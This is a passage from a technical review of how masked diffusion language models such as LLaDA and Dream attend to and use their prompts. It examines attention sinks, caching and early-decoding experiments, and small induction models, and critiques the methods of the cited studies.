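| End of text | under 1% | 4.0% | 28.7% |

Masks make up more than a third of LLaDA's sinks, a slightly larger share than in Dream. The contrast between content-based sinks in LLaDA and position-based sinks in Dream is therefore weaker than Rulli and colleagues suggest. A sink on a mask can't last, because the sampler eventually replaces the mask. A head that always attended to the rightmost remaining mask would produce the right-to-left movement of Dream's sinks without tracking anything in the prompt.

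Dai and colleagues found far fewer masks among the sinks. They average over the heads in a layer before applying the threshold, so a token that is a sink in only a few heads can fall below it. Prompt differences may also matter, since masks are a small part of the input when the prompt contains long passages.

Other measurements confirm that the sinks move. *DAWN* (2026) found shifting sinks in LLaDA, mostly on punctuation and special tokens. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged the position of the sinks across all layers and heads at each step. The variance of this average over a run was close to zero in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 but orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream. The sinks in the masked models generally drifted from earlier to later positions, the opposite of what Rulli and colleagues saw in Dream. Both results can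 be right, because the leftward movement appeared in particular heads, mainly in early layers, and an average over the whole network can hide it.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *SparseD* that each head's attention pattern in LLaDA 1.5 stayed very similar from step to step, which seems to contradict the findings above. An example in *Step-dLLM* (2026) helps reconcile the results. The patterns were nearly the same within steps 29 to 31 and within steps 39 to 41 but changed between the two groups, so attention evidently changes slowly enough to look fixed over a few steps.

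### From the prompt to the answer region

Sinks are often newlines or masks, so their movement is weak evidence of how much the model attends to the prompt. St Sauver (2026) measured attention to the prompt more directly in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*. He added a short plan, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to GSM8K prompts and recorded where LLaDA's answer positions attended over 64 steps. The table shows averages over nine layers and ten problems. The figures for the problem text are 100% minus the other two.

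| Part of the sequence | Share of tokens | Attention at the first step | Attention at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 24% | 42.6% | 25.2% |
| Problem | 21% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Answer region | 55% | 26.8% | 46.9% |

The prompt received 73% of the attention at the first step and 53% at the last. Nearly all of the decline was in attention to the plan, while attention to the problem hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also found heads whose attention to the answer region started low and increased. The likely reason is that committed tokens contain more information than masks.

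Attention shifts only partly away from the prompt. Even at the last step, the answer positions placed more than half of their attention on the prompt, which took up less than half of the sequence. However, the sample was only ten problems, and the prompts were unusual in containing a plan.

### Attention floating from layer to layer

Dai and colleagues call the movement of strongly attended positions "attention floating". In an example from 2WikiMQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, the favored position in the first layer was around 17 until step 14, then moved to 34, and moved to 46 after step 26. Attention in the last layer was concentrated on fewer positions, which differed from those in the first. The favored positions were also different in an example from GSM8K, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that attention adapts to the structure of each task.

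The drift in the first layer can be explained more simply by the sampler replacing masks with words. Query and key vectors in that layer change only where a token changes, so the favored position can move only because these new words change how their positions attend and how much attention they attract. The jumps from 17 to 34 to 46 show that the sampler was filling in the answer, and they would not require the network to find anything new in the passages. In deeper layers, the vectors can carry information from the whole sequence, so a change there could reflect something new that the network found in the passages.

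Dai and colleagues compared models by each layer's absorption rate, the total attention received by all sinks in that layer. In Llama and Qwen, the start token alone received a very large share of attention across the layers. The rates for LLaDA and Dream were lower, which Dai and colleagues interpret as weaker and more distributed attention.

However, averaging over heads can make strong sinks look weak. Suppose each of a layer's four heads puts 80% of its attention on one token. If that token is the same for all four heads, its average is 80%. If it is different for each head, each of the four tokens averages 20%, and none counts as a sink when the threshold is higher than that. A low absorption rate can therefore mean either that the sinks are weak or that they differ between heads.

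Dai and colleagues also split the attention score into lengths and an angle:

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert\,\lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

A score of 20 can come from a length product of 40 and a cosine of 0.5, or from a length product of 80 and a cosine of 0.25. In the shallow layers, floating tokens' scores were close to those of other tokens. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where floating tokens had both larger length products and larger cosines. After about layer 20, their length products were smaller than those of other tokens, and Dai and colleagues attribute their remaining advantage to the angle. Other tokens' scores also rose in these layers, so the difference shrank.

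The conclusion about lengths holds only when the cosine is positive. Reducing the product of the lengths lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. With a cosine of −0.5, reducing the product from 40 to 10 raises the score from −20 to −5. If most cosines in a deep layer are negative, these tokens may attract attention because their keys are short.

From this analysis, Dai and colleagues propose a "Shallow Structure-Aware, Deep Content-Focused" mechanism, in which shallow layers use formatting tokens to build a frame for the text and deeper layers attend to the words that carry its meaning. In their own results, however, attention to formatting tokens is strongest in the middle layers. There is also causal evidence that the first layer does more than register structure. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masked part of a factual statement in LLaDA's input and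 then restored internal values to see which ones brought the answer back. It found that attention in the first layer assembles the information that the next layers use to look up the fact. That experiment concerned facts stored in the weights, so retrieving facts from a passage in the prompt may work differently.

### Why a heavily attended token may contribute little

Attention weights only scale the value vectors, so a token with a large weight and a short value vector has little effect. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that sinks in masked models have large weights and short value vectors. In LLaDA, the average value vector had a length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, the lengths were 3.15 and 7.79.

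Suppose a head in LLaDA puts 60% of its attention on a sink and 40% on ordinary tokens. With these average lengths, the sink contributes a vector of length 1.4, while the ordinary tokens can contribute up to 3.0. An attention map would show the sink as the most important token, even though most of the head's output could come from the ordinary tokens. Attention on a sink adds little to the output, which is useful when the head has no relevant information to contribute.

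Rulli and colleagues tested how much the models depend on their sinks by blocking them during generation. At each step, they zeroed every head's attention to the 1, 5 or 10 sinks that were strongest in that head at the previous step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Test | Sinks blocked | Dream | LLaDA | MMaDA | Llama 3.1 |
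|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 82 | 76 | 54 | 85 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 75 | 55 | 37 | 1 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 60 | 37 | 16 | 66 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 64 | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 61 | 39 | 18 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 57 | 35 | 9 | 0 |

Blocking one attention sink ruined Llama's performance but barely affected the masked models. Dream lost three points on GSM8K, more than the "smaller than 1%" that Rulli and colleagues report in their text. Most of the HumanEval differences are within the margin of error, which is about three points for Dream and LLaDA. But blocking ten sinks lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 21 points.

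The comparison with Llama isn't exact. For Llama, Rulli and colleagues identified sinks using only the last token's attention, because an autoregressive model generates from that position. In the masked models, a sink that moved between the two steps was not blocked. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studied diffusion models outside language, identified and suppressed sinks separately at every step, and the same method would suit LLaDA. Blocking ten ordinary tokens as a control would also help, since the tenth-strongest "sink" in a head may carry real content.

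Rulli and colleagues suggest that the sampler protects masked models from the effects of blocking a sink. If blocking lowers the network's confidence in a token, confidence-based decoding leaves that position for later. They did not test this, but choosing positions at random would show whether the protection disappears. Masked models may also have many substitute sinks. When a head can't attend to one newline or mask token, it can attend to another with a similarly short value vector. Llama relies on a single start token, so when that token is blocked, its heads may have to spread their attention over words with much longer value vectors.

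Because sinks move in masked models, Myrzakhan and colleagues concluded that they matter less there, and gave sinks less influence when choosing which weights to remove. After half of LLaDA's weights were removed, the average benchmark score was 53.2 with this change and 52.7 without it. The change made almost no difference with another pruning method. These results are weak evidence about the sinks themselves, because the pruned model still had them.

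Helpful and harmful text can also both draw high attention. St Sauver repeated his measurement with plans of different quality and with random tokens in place of a plan. Sonnet's plans raised LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy by 11.6 points, while plans with the wrong strategy lowered it by about 16. Both received more than their share of attention in the early steps, and so did the random tokens. More coherent plans received more attention at the first step, but the amount of attention did not track the effect on accuracy. The measurement shows that LLaDA attends to the plan early, but it does not show how plans help, although St Sauver claims that it directly confirms this.

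### Retrieval heads and the flow between regions

Some attention heads specialise in finding relevant text in a long prompt. Dai and colleagues looked for these retrieval heads by scoring how often each head's strongest weights fell on the planted information while the model wrote its answer. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. This fits the idea that deeper layers focus on content, but Dai and colleagues did not switch the heads off to see whether the answer depended on them.

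Such a score can also be high when a head did not help find the answer. Once the sampler has committed part of an answer, a head can attend to the right place in the passage by matching those words with the same words there. Measuring the score before and after the answer is committed would separate heads that help find the answer from heads that only match it afterward.

Ablation experiments on autoregressive models test whether retrieval depends on particular attention heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy at finding a planted sentence from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 randomly chosen other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 58%, and the random control again had no effect.

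For masked models, the closest evidence on depth comes from work on how they recall stored facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) corrupted the name of a fact's subject, then restored internal values to recover the answer. This worked at the end of the subject's name in early to middle layers, and at the answer position in upper layers, where the effect came mainly through attention. Upper-layer attention thus helps deliver a fact to the answer, but this doesn't identify the heads that read a passage.

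Dai and colleagues also used a method called attention flow to combine attention from all layers into a single map. For each layer, they averaged the weights over heads and mixed the result in equal parts with an identity matrix, which represents what each position keeps in its own residual stream. They rescaled these matrices and multiplied them together, so each entry sums all the paths between two positions. They then averaged the entries within regions: the start token, the query, ten passages and the answer.

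Dai and colleagues placed the useful passage first, fifth or tenth. In the masked models, LLaDA and Dream, the strongest flow moved with the passage. In the autoregressive models, Llama and Qwen, the flow stayed concentrated on the start token. They therefore describe the autoregressive models as rigid and the masked models as actively reorganising their attention.

The method itself produces part of this contrast. With causal attention, the start token can attend only to itself, so flow can enter it but never leave. In LLaDA, the start token can also attend to other positions, so flow can leave it. If the weights leaving each position add up to 1, as in the usual version of the method, a start token in a causal model that receives 20% of the attention in each of 32 layers accumulates 97% of the flow. The formula that Dai and colleagues print instead rescales by the attention each position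 receives, so the size of this effect in their maps is uncertain.

Averaging within regions also favors the start token, because its region contains only one token. If the start token receives 10% of the flow and a 100-token passage receives 50%, the start token scores 10% and the passage only 0.5%. A peak at the start token therefore doesn't mean that Llama or Qwen isn't using the passage. The ablations in Qwen2.5 show that an autoregressive model can have a strong attention sink and still depend on heads that find the right text.

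The way the flow moves in LLaDA and Dream is better evidence, because the comparison is within each model. It shows that their attention depends on where the useful passage is. But the flow moves between prompts, whereas floating is a change between denoising steps within one run, and a model could have either without the other.

### Does the drift help the model use its context?

Sink movement across denoising steps probably accompanies context use without causing it. In the classification tests by Piskorz and colleagues, LLaDA and Dream learned from demonstrations about as well as autoregressive models even though they answered in a single denoising step, so their sinks had no chance to move. Dream's sinks also move over multiple steps, but it gained much less from retrieved passages than LLaDA did.

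Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they changed the sinks during training. They added a token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. This gave the heads a fixed place to put unneeded attention, and the token received a large share of the attention in the middle layers. They trained three pairs of models with and without this token, two starting from Qwen2.5 and one from scratch.

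The models with the fixed sink did better in 20 of 24 comparisons across eight benchmarks. The benchmarks most relevant to context are RACE, which asks questions about a passage, and LAMBADA, where the last word depends on the broader text. The fixed sink raised both scores in the two smaller pairs of models and lowered both by 0.2 points in the largest pair, at 1.5 billion parameters. Setting the extra token's value vector to zero worked about equally well, so the token was not helping by storing information.

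Giving the model a fixed sink didn't hurt these scores, as it should have if moving sinks were important for reading context. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that the movement makes generation less stable. Their results don't fully establish this either, because other sinks may still have moved after training and none of the models was as large as LLaDA. Running Dai and colleagues' passage experiment on these pairs would be a useful next test. If both models in a pair are equally robust to where the passage is placed, moving sinks can't explain that robustness.

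To find out what carries the information, researchers would have to ablate retrieval heads at chosen denoising steps. Two existing experiments are similar. Wang and colleagues limited each position in LLaDA 1.5 to its strongest 30% of attention weights during part of the run. The loss increased most when the limit covered the early steps, but the limit applied to attention on both the prompt and the answer region. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) switched off selected components in early layers of a masked model. This cut the model's Countdown accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while the controls scored 89.4%, but it did not target heads that read a passage.

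*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tested autoregressive models with a method that could serve as a template for diffusion models. For each new token, it identified the heads that were retrieving at that moment, switched them off and generated the token again. This damaged retrieval more than switching off the same number of heads chosen at random or chosen because they retrieve most often overall.

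In LLaDA, the experimenter would identify the attention heads on one set of prompts and ablate them on another, with random heads from the same layers as a control. The ablation would have to cover different stretches of denoising steps, because the network processes the prompt again at every step and could recover from an ablation lasting only one or two. It should also stop at the step where the sampler commits the answer, because later steps can't change it. Running the same ablation on questions without passages would show whether the heads matter for retrieval or for writing answers in general.

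A second intervention would leave the retrieval heads on and fix each head's attention to the sinks at its first-step level. If accuracy with passages then stayed the same, but collapsed when the retrieval heads were turned off, the sinks' drift would be a by-product. If fixing attention to the sinks stopped the model from using the passage, Dai and colleagues would be right about floating sinks.

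## Decoding records and caching tests: when prompt information is used and fixed

In the word-reversal run from the first section, the network gave "fan" the highest probability for the first place at step 1, but the sampler committed it at step 2. "Bed" became the top prediction for the second place at step 3 and was committed at step 4. The network can therefore predict a word before the sampler fixes it. The answer positions must read the query and the demonstrations at least once before the right prediction can appear. Because the standard procedure runs the whole prompt through the network at every step, this reading may also continue long after the word is fixed.

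A program can record when the network predicts each token and when the sampler fixes it by saving the network's output and the sampler's choices at each step. It is harder to tell when the network uses the prompt, because high attention on the prompt doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. To test this, researchers have to change the information available to the network and see whether the answer changes.

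### How early the right answer appears

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested LLaDA on GSM8K with an answer region of 256 tokens. They recorded the model's top guess for every position at every step and noted when the guesses first matched the correct answer. In some runs they added the suffix "Answer:" near the end of the region, followed by masks for the final result.

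| Sampler | Suffix | Matched within a quarter of the steps | Matched within half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking, blocks of 32 | no | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence remasking, blocks of 32 | yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random remasking, a single block | no | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's best-known result, that up to 97% of GSM8K problems can be decoded correctly in half the steps, comes from the last row. Random remasking partly explains this result. By the halfway point, the sampler has filled a random half of the positions, so a one-token answer has a 50% chance of being committed already. Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only runs that ended with the right answer, and committed tokens don't change, so about half of these one-token answers would be correct by halfway even if the network had never predicted them in advance.

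The first row is a better test of prediction. The sampler finishes the blocks from left to right, so at the halfway point it has filled only the first 128 positions. *Beyond Fixed* reports that LLaDA's GSM8K solutions average 234 tokens in a region of this size, so the final number is usually still masked at that point. The right answer had appeared by halfway in only 24% of the successful runs. The random runs used a different block length as well as a different rule, so the difference between 24% and 97% reflects both changes.

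The suffix raises the share from 24% to 76%, even though it shows only where the answer goes, not its value. Some of the delay in ordinary runs must therefore come from uncertainty about how long the solution will be and where the final number will appear. LLaDA solves about 77% of GSM8K problems with this sampler, so 76% of the successful runs is about 58% of all problems.

For MMLU, Li, Zhou and colleagues report matches by the halfway point in up to 99% of successful runs, the best result among their settings. The answer is one of four letters, and the program records the first match even if the guess changes later, so a run that switches between letters could match early by luck.

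In one of their examples, the final answer appears before the reasoning is complete. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. Halfway through the run, the text already ends with "The answer is 3", while the calculation 2 / 2 = 1 is still masked. The network can probably do this sum in one pass. For problems that need several passes, the answer should depend on intermediate results, for the reasons given in the theory section.

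### Stopping early without knowing the answer

A stricter test is to stop the run when the prediction looks settled, without checking whether it is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues developed a method called Prophet to do this. At each step, it averages the gap between the two highest logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) across the answer positions. If the average exceeds a threshold, Prophet fills every remaining mask at once. The threshold starts high and falls during the run.

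On GSM8K, Prophet stopped LLaDA after an average of 160 of 256 steps and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for full runs. Dream scored 75.2% with Prophet and 75.3% with full runs. So for many problems, roughly the last third of the steps did not change the final answer. Limiting LLaDA to 64 steps from the start, however, lowered its score to 58.8%. A low step limit makes the sampler commit several tokens at once throughout the reasoning, whereas Prophet does this only at the end.

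Sudoku and Countdown are closer to in-context learning because their prompts contained eight demonstrations. Dream scored 89.0% on Sudoku with or without Prophet, although Prophet used only about 7 of the 24 steps. LLaDA scored 15.3% on Countdown either way, and Prophet used about 12 of the 32 steps.

The Countdown result conflicts with one of the paper's explanations. On GSM8K, wrong answers usually changed for the last time in the final fifth of the run, and Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that wrong answers rarely trigger an early stop. But LLaDA got almost 85% of the Countdown problems wrong. If all those runs had used 32 steps, the average number of steps across all problems would have been at least 27. Many wrong answers must therefore have passed the confidence test early, so a prediction can be stable early on and still be wrong.

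The same problem affects the confidence curves that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured in LLaDA models in *Thinking Inside the Mask*. They split the answer region into a reasoning section and an answer section. At each step, they averaged the highest token probability across the answer positions. On GSM8K and MATH, this average rose quickly and stayed high while the reasoning was still changing. They conclude that the model often determines the correct answer well before it finishes the reasoning.

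The curves show confidence rather than correctness, and an average can hide low confidence in the token that matters most. If nine positions hold predictable formatting with a probability of 0.99 each and a tenth holds the number with a probability of 0.40, the average is still 0.93.

Jin and colleagues' decoding method provides better evidence. It keeps the answer section masked while the model writes its reasoning, then fills the whole section in one step once the average confidence passes a threshold, which clearly separates predicting the answer from committing to it. The faster of its two settings ran up to 4.1 times as fast as ordinary decoding on GSM8K, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the method also puts templates for each reasoning step into the masked region, and its slower setting raised accuracy by up to 17 points. The templates may have compensated for errors caused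 by stopping early, so the speedup alone doesn't show how soon an ordinary run has the answer.

### How the query's position changes the order of writing

The query-placement study by Li and colleagues, a different group, also recorded when the sampler committed each token. They averaged the order over 200 GSM8K problems:

- With the query after all the demonstrations, the model wrote almost strictly from left to right.
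- With the query first, it started at both ends of the answer and finished in the middle.
- With the query between demonstrations, it started from several places and had no simple order.

This may be why GSM8K accuracy fell when the query came first. A math solution usually ends with its result, so a sampler that starts at both ends may commit the result before the steps leading to it. Li and colleagues similarly argue that the irregular decoding order disrupts reasoning. They also argue that it helps with Sudoku, but they show the decoding order only for GSM8K. A direct test would keep the query first and force the sampler to write from left to right. If accuracy recovered, the decoding order would be responsible; otherwise, the cause would more likely be how the model reads a prompt with the query first.

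A plausible explanation for this pattern is that the sampler starts next to visible text, where predictions are more confident. The answer region has visible text only on its left when the query comes last, but on both sides when the query comes first, because it then sits between the query and a demonstration. This can't be the whole explanation, because an answer in the middle of the prompt also has text on both sides, and its decoding order was more complicated.

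Even with the query last, the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA tended to write from right to left in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (Kim and Ye, 2026). The prompts asked for answers of at most ten words, but the answer region was 32 tokens long, so much of it was probably end-of-text padding, which the model may commit first because it is easy to predict. Early commitments at the right-hand end would then show only that the model predicts a short answer.

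Li and colleagues also found that a token's confidence when the sampler commits it is a poor predictor of accuracy, since it was close to 1 for both good and bad query positions. Confidence averaged over the whole run was a much better predictor. This average is higher for tokens that become predictable early than for those that stay uncertain until their last step, so it partly measures how soon the answer became predictable.

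### Storing the prompt's keys and values

Most of the evidence about how these models use the prompt comes from efforts to make them faster. Caching methods compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them for many denoising steps, ignoring most of the changes that newly committed tokens would cause in them.

*dLLM-Cache* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt's internal vectors hardly change between neighbouring steps, while those at a few answer positions change much more. The method therefore recomputes the prompt at long intervals and the answer at short ones. Between full updates, it recomputes only the quarter of answer positions whose value vectors have changed most. *DyLLM* (2026), a later acceleration method, lists the intervals used for the instruction-tuned models. The accuracies below come from *dLLM-Cache*.

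| Model | Task | Steps between prompt updates | Steps between full answer updates | Accuracy without cache | With cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | GSM8K | 50 | 7 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| LLaDA | MBPP | 100 | 7 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| LLaDA | MATH | 50 | 1 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| LLaDA | MMLU-Pro | 51 | 3 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Dream | GSM8K | 25 | 2 | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| Dream | MBPP | 10 | 8 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Dream | MATH | 50 | 1 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
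| Dream | MMLU-Pro | 5 | 1 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

With an interval of 50, a 256-step run computes the prompt about six times. In three rows (MATH for both models and MMLU-Pro for Dream), the method recomputed the entire answer region at every step, so these rows isolate the effect of computing the prompt less often. Their accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also varied the prompt interval alone in LLaDA and found that longer intervals didn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they lengthened the interval for the answer region without updating its most changed positions in between.

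Dream's prompt intervals are the same as LLaDA's or shorter on all four tasks. One might expect Dream to tolerate old values better, because it began as a causal model, in which later text never alters the prompt's vectors. But the intervals were tuned for each task to balance speed and accuracy, so they don't measure how much each model needs fresh values.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) went further in *dKV-Cache*, using Dream's base version. One form of their method computes the prompt's keys and values at the start and never updates them. They compared this form with ordinary decoding at one step count and again at half that many steps.

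| Task | Demonstrations | More steps: ordinary | More steps: stored | Fewer steps: ordinary | Fewer steps: stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| MBPP | 3 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 37.2 | 33.5 |
| MMLU | 5 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| GPQA | 5 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 35.3 |

Most of these losses are small enough to be due to chance. The 1.8-point loss on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, is a difference of three problems. But the stored prompt did worse in all ten comparisons, so updating the prompt probably has some small benefit. Ma and colleagues say the loss is small because prompt tokens attend mainly to each other, so the answer has little effect on them.

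Fast-dLLM, a third method, is less informative because it also commits several tokens per step, so its results don't isolate the effect of caching. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), Fast-dLLM stores the keys and values of the prompt and finished blocks, and updates them only when a new block begins. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured a drop from 77.1% to 76.6% on GSM8K when they used it with LLaDA.

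### What caching tests, and what it leaves open

All these methods still let answer positions read the prompt throughout the run. Whenever a method recomputes an answer position, the network compares a new query vector with the stored keys and reads the stored values. Between full updates, however, Liu and colleagues' method recomputes only some answer positions and reuses earlier attention outputs for the rest. Some versions of Ma and colleagues' method skip positions that the sampler filled at earlier steps.

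Suppose the word-reversal model cached only its prompt after the first step and recomputed all four answer positions in each later step. It would process 29 positions in the first step and four in each of the other three, for a total of 41 instead of 116. All four answer positions could still attend to all 25 prompt tokens in every step.

Caching therefore removes one route by which information reaches the answer positions. In an ordinary run, a committed token can change a demonstration's representation, and the answer positions can then attend to the changed version. For example, once "key" is in fourth place, the vectors at the query could represent the three words that remain. With a cached prompt, the model has to work out the remaining words at the answer positions from the original vectors. The results show that this route contributes little on standard benchmarks, even with eight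 demonstrations in the prompt.

The first pass therefore gives the prompt a nearly sufficient representation, at least in Dream. The evidence is slightly weaker for LLaDA because Liu and colleagues occasionally updated the prompt's representation. Neither result shows when the answer positions stop using that representation. Caching would work equally well whether they used it only in the first few steps or until the end.

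Ma and colleagues found a much sharper change on the answer side. In LLaDA, a token's keys and values change most when the sampler commits it and are fairly stable afterwards. This is because the sampler replaces the mask only after the network has run, so the keys and values from that pass still represent a mask. The token itself first enters the network at the next step. When Ma and colleagues cached the keys and values too early, accuracy fell almost to zero as the share of cached tokens grew. Waiting one more step prevented this.

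### Retrieved passages against memorised facts

A retrieved passage may contradict what a model learned in training. Kim and Ye measured the passage's influence by running the network twice at each step, once with the passages and once with a note that no relevant context was available. Both runs received the same partly written answer. They then combined the two sets of logits at every masked position:

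$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{without}} + \lambda\,(\ell_{\mathrm{with}} - \ell_{\mathrm{without}})$$

At λ = 0 the prediction ignores the passages, and at λ = 1 it is the same as in ordinary retrieval. Kim and Ye choose λ separately for each position and step:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max}\tanh\!\left(\beta\,\frac{D}{H + \epsilon}\right)$$

D adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions to measure how much the passages change the prediction. H is the uncertainty of the prediction made with the passages, β sets the sensitivity, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A passage therefore gets more weight if it changes the prediction a lot and leaves little uncertainty.

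Kim and Ye tracked λ in LLaDA on Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries, using 200 examples whose passages contained the answer and 200 whose passages did not. Average λ stayed higher throughout the run when the passages contained the answer. Within a run, λ was highest beside tokens the sampler had just committed. Kim and Ye suggest that a new token provides useful local context for its neighbours, and that the passages then help resolve the remaining uncertainty there.

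But λ also rises when the uncertainty H falls, so it doesn't directly measure the passages' influence. With β = 0.1 and D = 5, λ is 0.46 if H is 1 and 0.96 if H is 0.25. Committed tokens make neighbouring predictions more certain, which could produce the same pattern even if the passages mattered no more at those positions than elsewhere. Plotting D alone would be more informative. One of D's two parts, averaged over many retrieved passages, equals the mutual information between a token and the passages, given the tokens already visible.

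D would also need careful interpretation in later steps, because both runs see a partial answer that the model wrote with help from the passages. That partial answer can contain information the passages provided. Once "New" is in place, the run without passages can predict "York" too, so D would fall toward zero even if the model had never memorised the fact.

The conflict affects the final answers. Without passages, LLaDA answered 9.1% of the Natural Questions examples correctly, by exact match with a reference answer. Adding passages raised this to 17.5% but made more than half of the originally correct answers wrong. For Dream, about a third of the originally correct answers became wrong. With adaptive λ, these shares fell to about a quarter for both models.

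In Kim and Ye's main experiments, λ_max is 1, so λ is always below its value in ordinary retrieval and their method can only weaken a passage. This conflicts with their claim that the method strengthens useful passages as well as weakening misleading ones. The method still raised LLaDA's score from 24.2% to 41.7% on questions whose passages contained the answer, but that gain can't come from giving these passages more weight.

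Answer format may explain part of it, because exact match counts a correct answer as wrong if it has extra words, and long passages may lead LLaDA to write more. LLaDA was also the only model without examples of short answers in its prompt. With passages, its exact-match score averaged 17.6% over five datasets, compared with 33.2% for Dream and about 31.5% for each of the two autoregressive models. Dai and colleagues had found that LLaDA was the best of the same four model families at using passages, so that ranking seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the scoring rule.

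### Hiding the prompt partway through

None of these experiments removes the prompt partway through a run and leaves it out. A direct test of whether later steps use the prompt would remove it from a chosen step k onward, let the sampler finish, and plot accuracy against k. Accuracy should fall if the remaining steps still depend on the prompt, and stay the same if the model has already transferred everything it needs into the partial answer.

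Suppose the demonstrations in the word-reversal example disappear but the query remains. Under the assumptions of the theory section, an ideal predictor's chance of a correct answer is 1 in 24 if they disappear at step 1, 1 in 6 at step 2, 1 in 2 at step 3 and 100% at step 4. A real model that failed when they disappeared at step 4 would be relying on demonstrations it no longer needed. The last word still has to come from the query, so the experimenter should hide the demonstrations and the query separately.

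The method of hiding matters too:

- Replacing the prompt with masks would add many masks to the input, and extra masks alone can lower LLaDA's accuracy.
- Blocking attention to the prompt would also remove any attention sinks there, which can lower accuracy by itself.
- Swapping the demonstrations for others of the same length and format, but with a different rule, would avoid both problems.

Swapping the demonstrations also makes the errors informative. If the new demonstrations sort the words alphabetically and the model starts to sort its words too, it must still be using the demonstrations. With a cached prompt, the experimenter could swap them by replacing the stored keys and values.

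If the sampler has fixed the answer before step k, hiding the prompt can't change it, so the model could still look independent of the prompt. The decoding method of Jin and colleagues avoids this by keeping the answer section masked until the end. An experimenter could hide a math problem while the model is still writing its reasoning, then check whether the model can get the final number from the reasoning alone. If it can't, the prompt was still needed at that point, even if the right number had been the top guess many steps earlier.

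The opposite experiment would hide the prompt for the first k steps, then reveal it while the answer section was still masked. If the model recovered fully, it would not need to read the prompt early. If it failed, the experimenter would have to check the reasoning written without the prompt, because mistakes in tokens already committed could mislead the model even after the prompt returned.

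## Small trained models: how a masked diffusion model copies from context

Attention maps and decoding records show where a large model attends and when its answer settles, but not which components produce the answer. Those components are easier to identify in a very small network, where researchers can switch off every attention head in turn and read the weights directly. Catruna and Radoi (2026) did this in *Induction in Both Directions*. They studied the behaviour that the induction circuit produces in autoregressive models, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy the token that stood there.

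### Matched models and a pure copying test

Catruna and Radoi trained autoregressive and masked models with one, two or three layers, using three random seeds for each. Each layer contains only attention, with 16 heads. Large models such as LLaDA also have an MLP in every layer, a small network that processes each position separately. Both kinds of model were trained on the same web text, about 16 billion tokens in sequences of 512, and differed only in the training objective and the direction of attention. The earlier comparisons of LLaDA with Llama were not controlled in this way.

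The training differed from LLaDA's in using a masking schedule that hides about 36% of tokens on average rather than half, and in omitting the factor 1/t from the loss. Neither change affects the ideal prediction, for the reasons given in the theory section.

Each test text is a sequence of 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Grammar and meaning don't help predict random tokens, so a model can do well only by finding the same place in the other copy. The forward test masks tokens in the second copy, so the answers come earlier in the text, and the reverse test masks tokens in the first copy, so the answers come later. Each of the 128 texts has 26 masked tokens, none of them adjacent, which gives 3,328 predictions in each direction.

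The induction score compares each prediction with one for a control text that has masks in the same places but no repetition:

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathrm{mean}\big(\ln p(x_i \mid \text{repeated text}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{control text})\big)$$

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. An autoregressive model has no mask token, so it takes the unmasked text as input and predicts each of the same tokens from everything to its left.

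One-layer models scored close to zero. Two-layer masked models scored 4.13 nats forward and 4.07 in reverse, so the repetition made the right token about 60 times as likely in either direction. With three layers, they scored 4.47 forward. The ability to copy appeared suddenly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 of the 250,000 training steps, and earlier in the masked models than in the autoregressive ones.

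Even so, these models don't copy reliably. If the test draws evenly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which these models use, the typical probability of the right token in the control text is at most one in 50,000, and 60 times that is at most about one in 800. The score shows that the network has found the source, but not that it would write the right token.

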